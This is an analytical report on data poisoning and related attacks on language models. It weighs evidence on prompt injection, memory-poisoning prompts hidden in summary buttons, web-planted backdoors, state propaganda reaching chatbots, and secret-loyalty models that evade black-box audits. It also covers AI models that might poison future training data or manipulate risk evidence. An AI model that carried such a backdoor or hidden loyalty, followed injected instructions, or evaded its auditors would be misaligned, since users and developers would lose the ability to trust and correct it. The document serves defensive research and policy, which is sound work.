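The obvious alternative to poisoning is prompt injection, which means putting hostile instructions in text that a deployed model reads. An injection either works immediately or fails, so the attacker can reword it and try again the same day. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes experiments in which researchers used hidden instructions to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and to take over a smart home. By contrast, Hu and colleagues used about half a million documents in a poisoning attack that got a 4-billion-parameter model to run a malicious command.

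An injected instruction usually stops working when the conversation ends. Attackers can avoid this by making the assistant store the instruction in its long-term memory. In ITPro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, a threat analyst at the security firm Conscia, says the people using this technique are still mostly researchers.

Advertisers, however, had already found it. Microsoft examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to influence what AI assistants remembered. As ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (2026) explains, the companies hid the prompts behind buttons offering an AI summary of a page. Anyone who clicked also told their assistant to treat the company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

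These companies wanted a model that favours one brand, which is roughly what Graf and colleagues tried to achieve with their comments about cars. By that study's figures, even an effect close to noise would take about 260,000 posts, while a button takes minutes to set up. The button affects only people who click it, and Microsoft found that the results varied between assistants and over time, but the companies evidently thought it was worth trying.

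### Attackers who can wait

Poisoning can do some things that prompt injection cannot. A backdoor would exist in every copy of a model and perhaps in other companies' products built on it, and the attacker could use it repeatedly until someone found it. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages may not stop a backdoor, because its trigger doesn't have to look like a command. An opinion planted by poisoning needs no trigger, so it could reach users who never open anything the attacker wrote.

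A rational attacker would compare the expected gain from each method:

p × V − C

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth and C is the cost. Suppose, purely for illustration, that injection works half the time and poisoning one time in a hundred. At equal cost, success through poisoning would have to be worth fifty times as much. For a criminal who wants one company's files, it almost certainly wouldn't be.

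A government might choose poisoning. ExecutiveGov notes that the Pentagon is adopting commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, which makes a hidden flaw in one of them more valuable to a foreign state. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker with even more to gain, who gives an advanced AI system a secret loyalty to someone who wants to seize power. That attacker would need to succeed only once, even after many failures. But Forethought calls its piece a rough research note, and a secret loyalty is much more complex than a command triggered by a file path. The potential harm justifies studying the threat, but we can infer little from it about how likely anyone is to succeed.

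Florian Tramèr, another member of Carlini's team, told IEEE Spectrum that the biggest incentive for poisoning would come once companies used text models in applications such as search engines. Companies have since done so, but a chatbot that searches the web will also read an attacker's page directly, which gives attackers an easier method than poisoning.

Some attackers would find poisoning worthwhile even if it rarely succeeded. A propagandist would write false articles for human readers anyway, so any effect on a model is a bonus. Protesters may be satisfied with the publicity.

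### A search for past domain attacks

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They looked for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different pictures.

They began with Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original pictures. Among the domains that hosted more than ten of these, they compared visual content and found one domain that a speculator had bought and that answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. With a stricter comparison, which flags any change to a file, they found two more domains. Both had let their registrations lapse for a while but still had their original owners, and the pictures had only been re-encoded.

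LAION-400M was harder to check because its makers had not kept the original pictures. The team compared CLIP's numerical summaries of the pictures at release with its summaries of pictures they downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, 183 million pictures across 4.2 million domains had changed by this measure, about 45% of the dataset. The team examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found nothing malicious.

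The search of Conceptual Captions was fairly thorough for large domains. In LAION-400M, the team inspected roughly one in a thousand changed domains, so they would probably have missed an attacker who bought a few small ones. They could also have missed pictures made to look different to a person but nearly the same to the comparison method, or an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain. The search could not detect poison served only between the two downloads or after August 2022.

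Both checks ended before the paper came out in 2023, at a time when few people had reason to think of the attack. They are decent evidence that nobody was poisoning these datasets on a large scale by then, but they can't show whether that changed after Carlini and colleagues published the method and its cost.

### Incidents that people call poisoning

Accounts of real-world poisoning often group very different events together. The table separates changes to training data from effects on a model, and gives other explanations for those effects.

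| Case | Was training data changed? | Did a model's behaviour change? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's chatbot (2016) | Users fed it abuse; how much it learned from is unclear | Yes, it posted abuse | Repeating users' words on request |
| Gmail's spam filter (2017–2018) | Spammers submitted false reports | Not shown publicly | – |
| Pravda network (2025) | Not shown | Chatbots sometimes repeated its claims | Live web retrieval, probably in many cases |
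| Poison Fountain (2026) | Not shown | Not shown | – |
| Nightshade (since 2024) | Altered pictures are online; their use in commercial training is unknown | In laboratory tests | – |
| Prompts in summary buttons (2026) | No | Varied between assistants | Stored memory |

Tay and Gmail come closest to the classic idea of an outsider corrupting a system that learns. Tay was a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft took offline within a day. In some of its most abusive messages, Tay was repeating users' words because they told it to, which required no learning. Microsoft did not explain Tay's design in enough detail to show how much of the remaining abuse came from training on earlier conversations.

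The Gmail case is a clearer example of attempted poisoning. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that attackers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's spam filter. They reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let similar ones through. It is not clear whether any attempt succeeded.

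Both systems took in user feedback quickly, so the sceptics' objection about waiting doesn't apply to them. A spammer can send another batch of messages and see how many arrive. Someone planting text for a language model's pretraining can't see results that quickly, so these cases are better precedents for attacks on user ratings than for attacks on web data.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The sites get few visitors (The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 a day for one of them), which is one reason to suspect that the operators are writing for machines. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, named the practice "LLM grooming" in early 2025. Its researchers later described the intent only as "potential" in an article for the Bulletin of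 the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of answers, debunked them in nearly half, and gave no clear verdict in the rest (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

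This became a widely cited example of data poisoning, but Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Many chatbots search the web before they answer. If a Pravda article turns up in the results, a chatbot can repeat it even if the article wasn't in its training data. Meduza (2025) quoted the phrase "retrieved data" under a headline about flooded training data. The distinction matters because a company can block a website from its search results in a day, but a false claim learned in training would remain even with search switched off.

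*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower figures. On 22 April 2025, the team put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Another count found that 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, four of which used the site as support. The team criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

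The type of question had a large effect on whether a chatbot cited Pravda. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims (3 questions) | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard (5 questions) | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims matching Pravda stories (5 questions) | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", topics on which reputable sources have published little, so that a search finds mainly unreliable ones. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all types of question. That doesn't quite follow, because a propagandist can invent a story that no reputable outlet has covered and fill the void first. The team acknowledges this possibility. Lawfare likewise treats accidental exposure and deliberate manipulation as separate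 problems that both occur.

Their case that retrieval explains the citations is stronger, but it doesn't explain all the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. At least 17 of the false answers did not rely on a Pravda link. They could have come from other websites, training data or ordinary mistakes, and there was no way to tell which from the study.

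The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) later tried some of NewsGuard's questions and found no Pravda links. It described its test as anecdotal, and the chatbot companies had already had months to react to NewsGuard's report.

A better test would ask models the same questions with web search switched off. It would compare models whose training data ended before each story appeared with models whose data ended afterward. If only the later models repeated the story, training would be the likely cause. Wikipedia is one possible route into training data for the network's stories. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors steadily used Pravda sites as sources, and many developers train on Wikipedia. But a footnote may include none of the cited article's text, and the finding does not show that any model learned from the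 network's stories.

### State media in training data

There is better evidence that state media affect what models learn, although governments may not have intended it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies in *State media control influences large language models*. They found Chinese state-coordinated news in open training datasets, ran pretraining experiments on its effects, and tested commercial models. Questions in Chinese drew more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English. Across countries, answers in a country's language favoured the people in power more when its media were less free.

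The team writes in its summary for Good Authority that none of the six studies could prove the claim alone, because commercial developers don't disclose their training data. People also write differently about politics in different languages for reasons other than state control. The pretraining experiments make the explanation more convincing, since the researchers added the state's text and observed the effect directly.

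This shows that a state can probably tilt a commercial model's answers just by publishing so much that its text makes up a noticeable share of what exists in a language. It is not data poisoning under the usual definition, because governments control the news mainly to influence their citizens. The result fits the earlier evidence that the share of poisoned text matters more for changing a model's opinions than for planting a backdoor. Waight and colleagues conclude that states now have a greater incentive to control the media, in the hope of shaping models too. The operators of a small network of little-read websites would find it much harder to publish that much text.

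### Protest campaigns

Protesters have openly tried to poison AI models. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links that lead AI companies' crawlers to code with logic errors and other bugs. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the group as wanting "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". He adds that it is unclear how many sites will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter out the code.

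The campaign's goal is hard to achieve because an availability attack does less damage when the poisoned share of the data is smaller. A few thousand participating sites might supply a lot of text, but deduplication and quality filters would remove some of it, and a developer who knows about the campaign can train another filter on samples from the same links. A source told *The Register* that the group's members work for major American AI companies. If so, their access at work would be a greater danger than the links.

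Artists have a narrower goal. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, makes faint changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong thing, such as associating pictures of dogs with cats. This worked in laboratory tests. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that artists use the tool before posting their work, but that AI companies filter and review their data, which makes a commercial system considerably harder to poison. Artists could also consider the tool a success if it merely discouraged companies from taking their pictures.

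Some pranks on AI products don't involve training. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) recounts how Google's AI Overviews described an invented cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. AI Overviews summarises search results, so a single web page might be enough to produce such an answer. Wilkowski doubts that these methods are real resistance to the AI industry.

These campaigns disprove the idea that nobody would bother. They do not show that an outsider can noticeably change a large commercial model.

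### Reports from security companies

Security companies describe other incidents, though these need careful reading. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* claims that the threat is no longer theoretical and cites the discovery, in May 2026, of malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face. Such malware attacks the computer of whoever opens the download, and the attacker does not have to change what any model has learned. If anything, the case supports Apruzzese and colleagues, since the attacker chose a method that software criminals have used for years. Vectra AI also says that none of the sources it checked gave a figure for how often poisoning occurs.

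Lakera, which sells protection for AI systems, lists an incident from January 2025 in which hidden prompts in GitHub code comments poisoned a DeepSeek model during fine-tuning. If confirmed, this case would be more important because it would show that planted public text had changed a model through training. Lakera calls the model "DeepThink-R1", which mixes up the name of DeepSeek's R1 model with that of a mode in its chatbot. The case can count as a successful attack only after independent confirmation, ideally from comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. Even then, it would be evidence about one fine-tuned model, not the pretraining of a frontier system.

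### How much the lack of confirmed attacks shows

As late as December 2026, ITPro's overview of poisoning threats to business relied on laboratory studies and hidden prompts that Microsoft had found. It described no confirmed attack on a frontier model's training data. Public reports are a poor guide to hidden attacks, so the lack of a confirmed case doesn't show that none has happened.

Suppose that each successful attack has a probability d of becoming public. The chance that n attacks all remain unknown is

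(1 − d)^n

if they come to light independently. When d is 10%, thirty attacks would all stay hidden only about 4% of the time. When d is 1%, they would do so 74% of the time. These values are only illustrations, but they show that the meaning of the silence depends on how visible the attack is.

Broad attacks would be fairly visible. Developers and customers would notice a model that wrote much worse code, and journalists can test a chatbot for propaganda without access to its training data, as NewsGuard did. So the lack of a clear success is reasonable evidence that broad attacks are rare or don't work well.

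A backdoor is much less visible, and investigators might not recognise it even after someone had used it. If an agent read an attacker's page and ran a malicious command, investigators would probably suspect prompt injection first, and the attacker's text on the page would seem to confirm it. Apruzzese and colleagues had the same difficulty with evasion. They called the proof they wanted *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for something practically impossible to prove, and admitted that attackers might be computing gradients without anyone being able to show it.

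Timing weakens the evidence further. The 250-document result appeared in October 2025, and an attacker inspired by it would have had to publish the pages, wait for a crawler and then wait for the next model. Only the newest models could be affected by such an attack, and outsiders have had little time to detect it. Microsoft found the advertisers' prompts because they were in links it could examine, but only developers can search their private training data in the same way.

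The record gives some reason to think that crude poisoning of frontier models is uncommon, but very little evidence about whether a patient state has tried to plant a backdoor. Laboratory results give a better reason to doubt that such an attempt has succeeded, because the command-running backdoor became reliable only with far more poisoned data than most outsiders could place.

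## What follows for the security of frontier training

A developer has to choose its defences without knowing whether anyone has ever tried to plant a backdoor in a frontier model. It can still estimate each threat's likelihood, multiply it by the harm a success would do, and set the result against the cost of a defence. A defence is worth its cost c when

b + Σ (pᵢ × Hᵢ × rᵢ) > c

where pᵢ is the chance that threat i succeeds, Hᵢ is the harm if it does, and rᵢ is the share of the risk that the defence removes. The sum covers every threat that the defence reduces. The remaining term, b, is what the defence is worth for other reasons, such as catching accidental errors in the data.

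Nobody can reliably estimate the probability that an attack will succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a backdoor would do $1 billion of harm and that a defence would halve the risk. The defence is worth $5 million if the attack has a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, but only $5,000 if the chance is one in a hundred thousand. The dispute over how realistic these attacks are therefore matters a great deal for expensive defences, but hardly at all for those that cost almost nothing or that a developer would want anyway.

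### Ranking the threats

The table lists six kinds of threat in descending order of priority for a developer that trains its own frontier models. The last three columns are inferences from the arguments on each side, not published rankings.

| Threat | Access needed | Strongest demonstration | Weakest link in the evidence | Sceptics | Cheap-attack view | Exposure view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
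| Insiders | Permission to change training data or models, or stolen credentials | Hubinger and colleagues: a backdoor survived safety training | No confirmed case at a frontier developer; experiments skip internal controls | High | Medium | High |
| Corrupted fine-tuning or preference data | Work as an annotator or supplier, or an account whose chats the developer uses | Sanderson and colleagues: near 100% success with about 22 poisoned refusals and 1% of comparisons | Unknown how much poison developers' checks catch | Medium | High | High |
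| Web-planted backdoors | Ability to publish a page or comment | Souly and colleagues: gibberish from 250 documents; Hu and colleagues: malicious commands at 0.1% poison | No test from live page to finished model | Low | High | Medium |
| Web-planted claims | Ability to publish a page or comment | Zhang and colleagues: planted preferences persisted at 0.1% poison | Graf and colleagues found that they nearly vanished in larger models | Low | Medium | Medium |
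| Compromised datasets or base models | Control of a listed domain, a dataset or a supplier's model | Zhan and colleagues: 76% success after later training | Frontier developers mostly train their own models | Low | Medium | Low |
| Availability attacks | Control of a large share of the data | Halder and colleagues: damage grows with the poisoned share | Outsiders are unlikely to supply enough | Low | Low | Low |

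Insiders are the first priority because the sceptics' objections do not apply to them. An employee who can change training data may be able to bypass the filters, knows how the developer trains its models, and can perhaps check whether the planted behaviour survived. It is uncertain whether anyone with that access would misuse it and whether colleagues would notice.

Outsiders can also steal an insider's access. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, describes a hypothetical attack in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of several pretraining engineers. The officers use them to study the company's data filters, then fill public code repositories with poisoned text that will pass those filters. This attack falls into two rows of the table, and the theft makes the web poisoning much more likely to work. An attacker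 could study the filters without stealing credentials if the developer had published them, as the makers of Olmo 3 did.

Corrupted fine-tuning data comes second because a supplier can provide a larger share of the data than successful attacks needed in experiments. Web-planted backdoors could do as much harm, but an outsider might need from a few hundred to half a million documents, depending on which experiment is the better guide. Banerjee and Aarne say such attacks are already happening. Their example appears to be the DeepSeek incident that Lakera listed. They attribute it to a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who reportedly used the planted text to get past the model's safety training. But they cite an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the case lacks independent confirmation.

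Planted claims are more likely to have some effect, since state media already seem to influence models, but the harm is usually smaller. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic ideological bias the least worrying kind of hidden behaviour because standard tests can detect it fairly easily. That is plausible for opinions about a government, but a developer is much less likely to test whether its model prefers one brand of car to another.

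For a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model, a compromised base model would rank near the top of the threats. Frontier developers face some of this risk too. OpenAI says in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it generated training data with its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and with specialised models, some from third parties. A hidden preference in any of these models could affect the text it generates.

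Availability attacks, which make a model perform worse, are the lowest priority. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to put much effort into them at present. Past state sabotage has targeted weapons programmes and critical infrastructure, as in the Stuxnet attack on nuclear weapons development. The two expect states to have more incentive to sabotage models if AI becomes central to weapons.

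### Defences worth having even if the sceptics are right

Adding hashes to image lists takes little effort, but strict checking discards some harmless pictures. A developer that runs its own crawler can use hashes as part of the process recommended in joint guidance from the NSA and allied agencies. The guidance advises organisations to sign a dataset when they take it in, store it in a database that records every change, and check the database's certificate before a training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the database.

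Like any hash check, this misses pages that were malicious from the start, but it helps with the first threat in the table by making the data harder for an employee or intruder to alter later. It would also catch disk errors and engineers' mistakes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of goals last updated in October 2026, reports that the company began signing all the tokens that pass through its internal systems, and that the signatures have already caught one rare and harmless fault.

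Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and who changed it. The joint guidance recommends that the person who revises a dataset sign the revision, including for fine-tuning and human-feedback data. These records limit the damage once someone discovers poisoning, though they don't prevent it. If a developer discovers ten malicious examples from one annotator, it can find and remove everything else that person contributed. Without records, it might have to distrust the supplier's entire output. Developers already have reason to keep much of this information, because they need to know their sources to handle copyright claims and opt-outs.

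Access control over fine-tuning data is more burdensome because it slows people down. A developer could require a second person to approve each change, and could limit how much any one supplier contributes to each type of data. The limit would have to cover example answers and comparisons together, given the effect that small amounts of poison in both stages had in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. Developers already restrict access to protect trade secrets and model weights, and the same systems can cover training data.

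Randomised or delayed snapshots are mainly for publishers such as Wikipedia to adopt, but a developer can get part of the benefit by comparing two successive snapshots of an article and leaving out text that editors removed in between. This would add about two weeks' delay for English Wikipedia. OpenAI's web crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended around May 2026 and the model came out on 3 September, so two more weeks would have made its web text only slightly less current.

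Another inexpensive defence is to limit what a model can do once it is in use. Matsuoka points out that an agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, even if a trigger makes it try. He recommends enforcing these limits in separate software that the model can't override, and protecting backups from agents that might damage them. The same limits work against prompt injection, which attackers already use, so developers should adopt them even if nobody poisons a frontier model. They don't help when the harmful output is a biased answer, or flawed code that a person then installs.

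### Separating and scanning the data

A developer could extract comments separately from the rest of a page and discard them or filter them more strictly. This would block most of the route that Graf and colleagues studied. Ordinary deduplication does not block it, because it compares whole documents and the pages around the planted comments differ. When Graf and colleagues added document-level deduplication, it did not change how many planted comments survived.

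Removing comments from training data discards useful text, and the loss is much greater for sites that consist entirely of user contributions. A developer is unlikely to give up public code repositories or question-and-answer forums, but it could limit how much it takes from any one account or from recently created accounts. Removing comments may be worthwhile just to get rid of spam, but whether it helps or harms a finished model is an open question.

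Chats with users need separate handling too. OpenAI says it may train on conversations from people who use ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, depending on their privacy settings. Limits per account could help here as well, as caps per device did in Shejwalkar and colleagues' simulations.

Developers can also have a language model flag suspicious training examples. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this on mixtures of harmless chats and poisoned conversations that encouraged extreme actions to benefit a particular politician. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each of 100 random conversations from each mixture was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

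| Poisoned share of the mixture | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Given the top rating | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring identifies poison reliably and should be a main line of defence. The numbers are too small for much confidence, and more than half of the poisoned conversations apparently did not receive the top rating. But one correct flag could be enough to start an investigation, and these poisoned shares are far higher than an outsider could achieve.

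False alarms are a bigger problem at scale. The monitor gave two harmless conversations the top rating in each sample, a rate of about 2%. If that rate held for the 2.1 million example answers in the Olmo 3 recipe, a developer would have to investigate more than 40,000 harmless examples, which it could give to a stronger model for a second reading. For a web dataset of 15 trillion tokens, split into documents of 1,680 tokens, the same rate would produce about 180 million false alarms, when the developer might be looking for 250 poisoned documents. So scanning every item is realistic for fine-tuning data, but scanning pretraining data would require a much more precise monitor.

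Checking only a sample is cheaper but easily misses small amounts of poison. If a developer reviews a random share s of its examples and k of them are poisoned, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k

A random 1% sample of the data has about a 20% chance of including at least one poisoned example if there are 22 in total, and about a 60% chance if there are 90. The reviewer must then recognise the example as poison.

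### Testing a pipeline with harmless poison

Planting harmless poison, as Zhang and colleagues suggested, is the most useful response to the uncertainty about web-planted backdoors, because it replaces a guess about p with data. The text itself costs very little.

The simplest test poison is a canary, a string that appears nowhere else. *Winter Soldier* (2025), which studies how to implant secrets in a model through its training data, treats inserting the secret directly as the most effective method but also the easiest to detect. The earlier methods it compares itself with need the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually can't get these from a commercial model, but its developer can, and so could detect that a canary had become slightly more likely long before the model wrote it.

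Testing only with canaries, which are odd strings planted in the data, would make some pipelines look safer than they are, because paraphrasing removes odd strings far more often than it removes ordinary claims. A good test would also include a harmless backdoor and ordinary sentences about an invented product.

The developer would count how many items remained after crawling, extraction and each filter. Graf and colleagues' figures suggest that about 4% of posted comments would survive extraction and filtering, so if 3,000 comments were still online when the crawler came, about 120 would reach the training data. If the developer posted 3,000 comments on cooperating websites and found none in the training data, it could be about 95% confident that the survival rate was below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That would be strong evidence that the developer's pipeline was much harder to poison through comments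 than the open pipeline Graf and colleagues tested.

The same method works for suppliers. A developer could put deliberately wrong preference labels into a batch and record how many its reviewers catch. It would have to mark every test item in its records, use only harmless behaviours, and remove the wrong labels before training. Testing whether planted behaviour survives in a finished model is expensive because the behaviour has to be included in a full training run. If a run is going ahead anyway, the test mostly adds staff time and a small risk that a user discovers the planted behaviour and distrusts the model.

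### Models that serve a hidden party

Searching a finished model for poison is harder, especially if the attacker wanted something more flexible than a fixed response to a trigger. A model with a secret loyalty, for example, covertly advances the interests of a particular person, company or state (its "principal") and adapts its behaviour to the situation. Banerjee and Aarne think today's models lack the intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker but may acquire them soon.

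Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first test models with a narrow version of such a loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open model, in three sizes of up to 32 billion parameters, using about 60,000 synthetic conversations. The models learned to encourage users to act on extreme views, even through violence, when those actions would benefit a certain politician. The training data also included similar conversations about other politicians, in which the model refused. In new conversations that met the conditions, models of every size showed the behaviour about 70% of the time. With other politicians, they showed it at most once in 100 conversations.

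The researchers then tried to find the loyalty without looking inside the models. They used an automated auditor called Petri and five fixed techniques, such as questioning the model directly or writing the start of its answer for it. When the auditors did not know the politician's name, none of the fixed techniques worked, even if they knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. When they knew the name, the success rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the model.

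These results partly reflect how fragile the behaviour was. Even when Petri was given both the politician and the conditions, it triggered the behaviour in only 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models. It almost never did so in versions trained on a mixture with more harmless data. A loyalty that rarely appears outside conversations like those in training is hard to find, but it is also less useful to its principal. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better training data could make the loyalty more dependable.

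An auditor could search for a loyalty by testing a list of possible principals and conditions one pair at a time. With 100 of each and 20 conversations per pair, the search would take 200,000 automated conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a search over even a moderately broad list too expensive. A frontier developer might be able to afford it, but would find a loyalty only if its principal and conditions were on the list.

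The experiment also supports ranking insiders and suppliers above people who plant web pages. A simple backdoor trained the same way worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000. The researchers added the loyalty at the end of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would survive later training. An insider could also add it at the end, but an outsider who plants web text could not.

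Looking inside the model may work better. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which simple statistical classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It is unknown whether this would work against an attacker who trains the model to avoid detection. False alarms are also a problem, as with the scanner that flagged all 17 clean models as suspicious. Matsuoka adds that a trigger can depend on the date, the organisation or the tools an agent has, so testing a model in a chat window is not enough to certify it for use in an agent.

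Developers already test models for deception and other unwanted behaviour, and it makes sense to search for backdoors too. But finding none is too weak as evidence to justify relaxing controls on the training data. According to NDTV, Anthropic expects backdoors from intentional poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

### What developers say about their own controls

Anthropic has published the most detail about insiders. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes recommendations for all frontier developers once AI can automate the work of large research teams. Developers should then be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use that AI to cause catastrophic harm, including by modifying models without authorisation. This would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic says that it can't commit to following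 these recommendations unilaterally.

The company's own plans are less ambitious. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs that insiders, attackers or AI models have manipulated training. By July 2027, it aims to have completed most of a list of security improvements that would protect model training as well as model weights. It calls these public goals rather than firm commitments, and it has already changed or retired several other goals.

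As part of one of the retired goals, Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of its fine-tuning data and rewards for consistency with its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. It stopped doing this routinely because the review found nothing that other checks had missed, and a later repeat also flagged nothing. Stopping was a reasonable way to save effort on ordinary quality control, but the results are weak evidence that the data contained no poison. Anthropic does not give the size of the sample, and a few dozen poisoned examples could easily fall outside it.

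Anthropic also treats its models as potential insiders. It listed "Poisoning the training data of future models" as a possible pathway in its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and again in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview. A model that writes training data or runs data pipelines has much the same access as an employee. This complicates the plan to have AI search the records, since a compromised model could overlook signs of its own tampering. Anthropic acknowledges a related danger in its scaling policy, that AI systems could manipulate the evidence developers use to assess risk.

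The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. This was not a poisoning incident, since these filters do not check for poisoned data, but it shows that a safeguard can be missing from a major channel for a long time. No team of people could monitor such a channel by reading all 133 million chats.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's data sources only in general terms, as it did for GPT-5.5. It trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, including data from Common Crawl, its own crawler, partners, users and vendors. It lists the main websites it crawled only by category, such as academic repositories and "community and general-interest sites". It mentions filters for quality, safety, personal information and illegal content, but does not mention poisoning.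 The GPT-5.6 system card gives no more detail, and its section on data and training takes up less than a page, according to its table of contents.

These documents do not disclose how many poisoned items the developers' checks would catch, how much any one supplier or user can contribute, whether the developers test their pipelines with planted text, or whether anyone has found a real poisoning attempt.

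Some secrecy is justified. Anthropic says it removes details from its roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers. But a developer could publish the survival rate of its test poisons without revealing how the filters work. It could also show those details to outside evaluators under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and plans to publish a proposal by December 2026 on how governments could support such access.

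### Official guidance and law

The joint guidance led by NSA is the most specific official advice on poisoned data, but it is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that use AI. It recommends that they ask suppliers to certify that datasets and models contain no data known to be compromised. Such a certificate doesn't cover poison that nobody has discovered. The agencies also admit that they can't yet prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data. They advise organisations not to use it for now unless they have the resources to check it.

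Some of the advice works poorly against backdoors. The guidance suggests adding clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, suggest that diluting the poison would do little against a backdoor. The guidance also says that sudden changes in a model's performance suggest an attack, while slow ones suggest that the world has changed since training, but a backdoor may cause neither kind of change.

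Another suggestion is to trust information only if it appears on many websites. This would defeat an attacker who bought a few domains, but the comment attack spreads the same claim across thousands of unrelated sites, so the rule could make that claim look more trustworthy.

NIST, the US standards agency, published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025 that distinguishes availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. It gives researchers and companies a shared vocabulary but does not require developers to do anything. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary security standards with concrete technical instructions for each stage of development. They also recommend that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. These exercises would provide some of the evidence missing from the table, particularly if the companies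 had to insert the poison through live web pages and supplier accounts instead of placing it directly in the data.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to address data poisoning where appropriate. For the most capable general-purpose models, it requires adequate cybersecurity but no particular defence against poisoning. The Act also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The form for these summaries has questions about how the developer respects copyright and removes illegal content, but none about tampering. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote "N/A" in the optional final field for anything else relevant to data processing.
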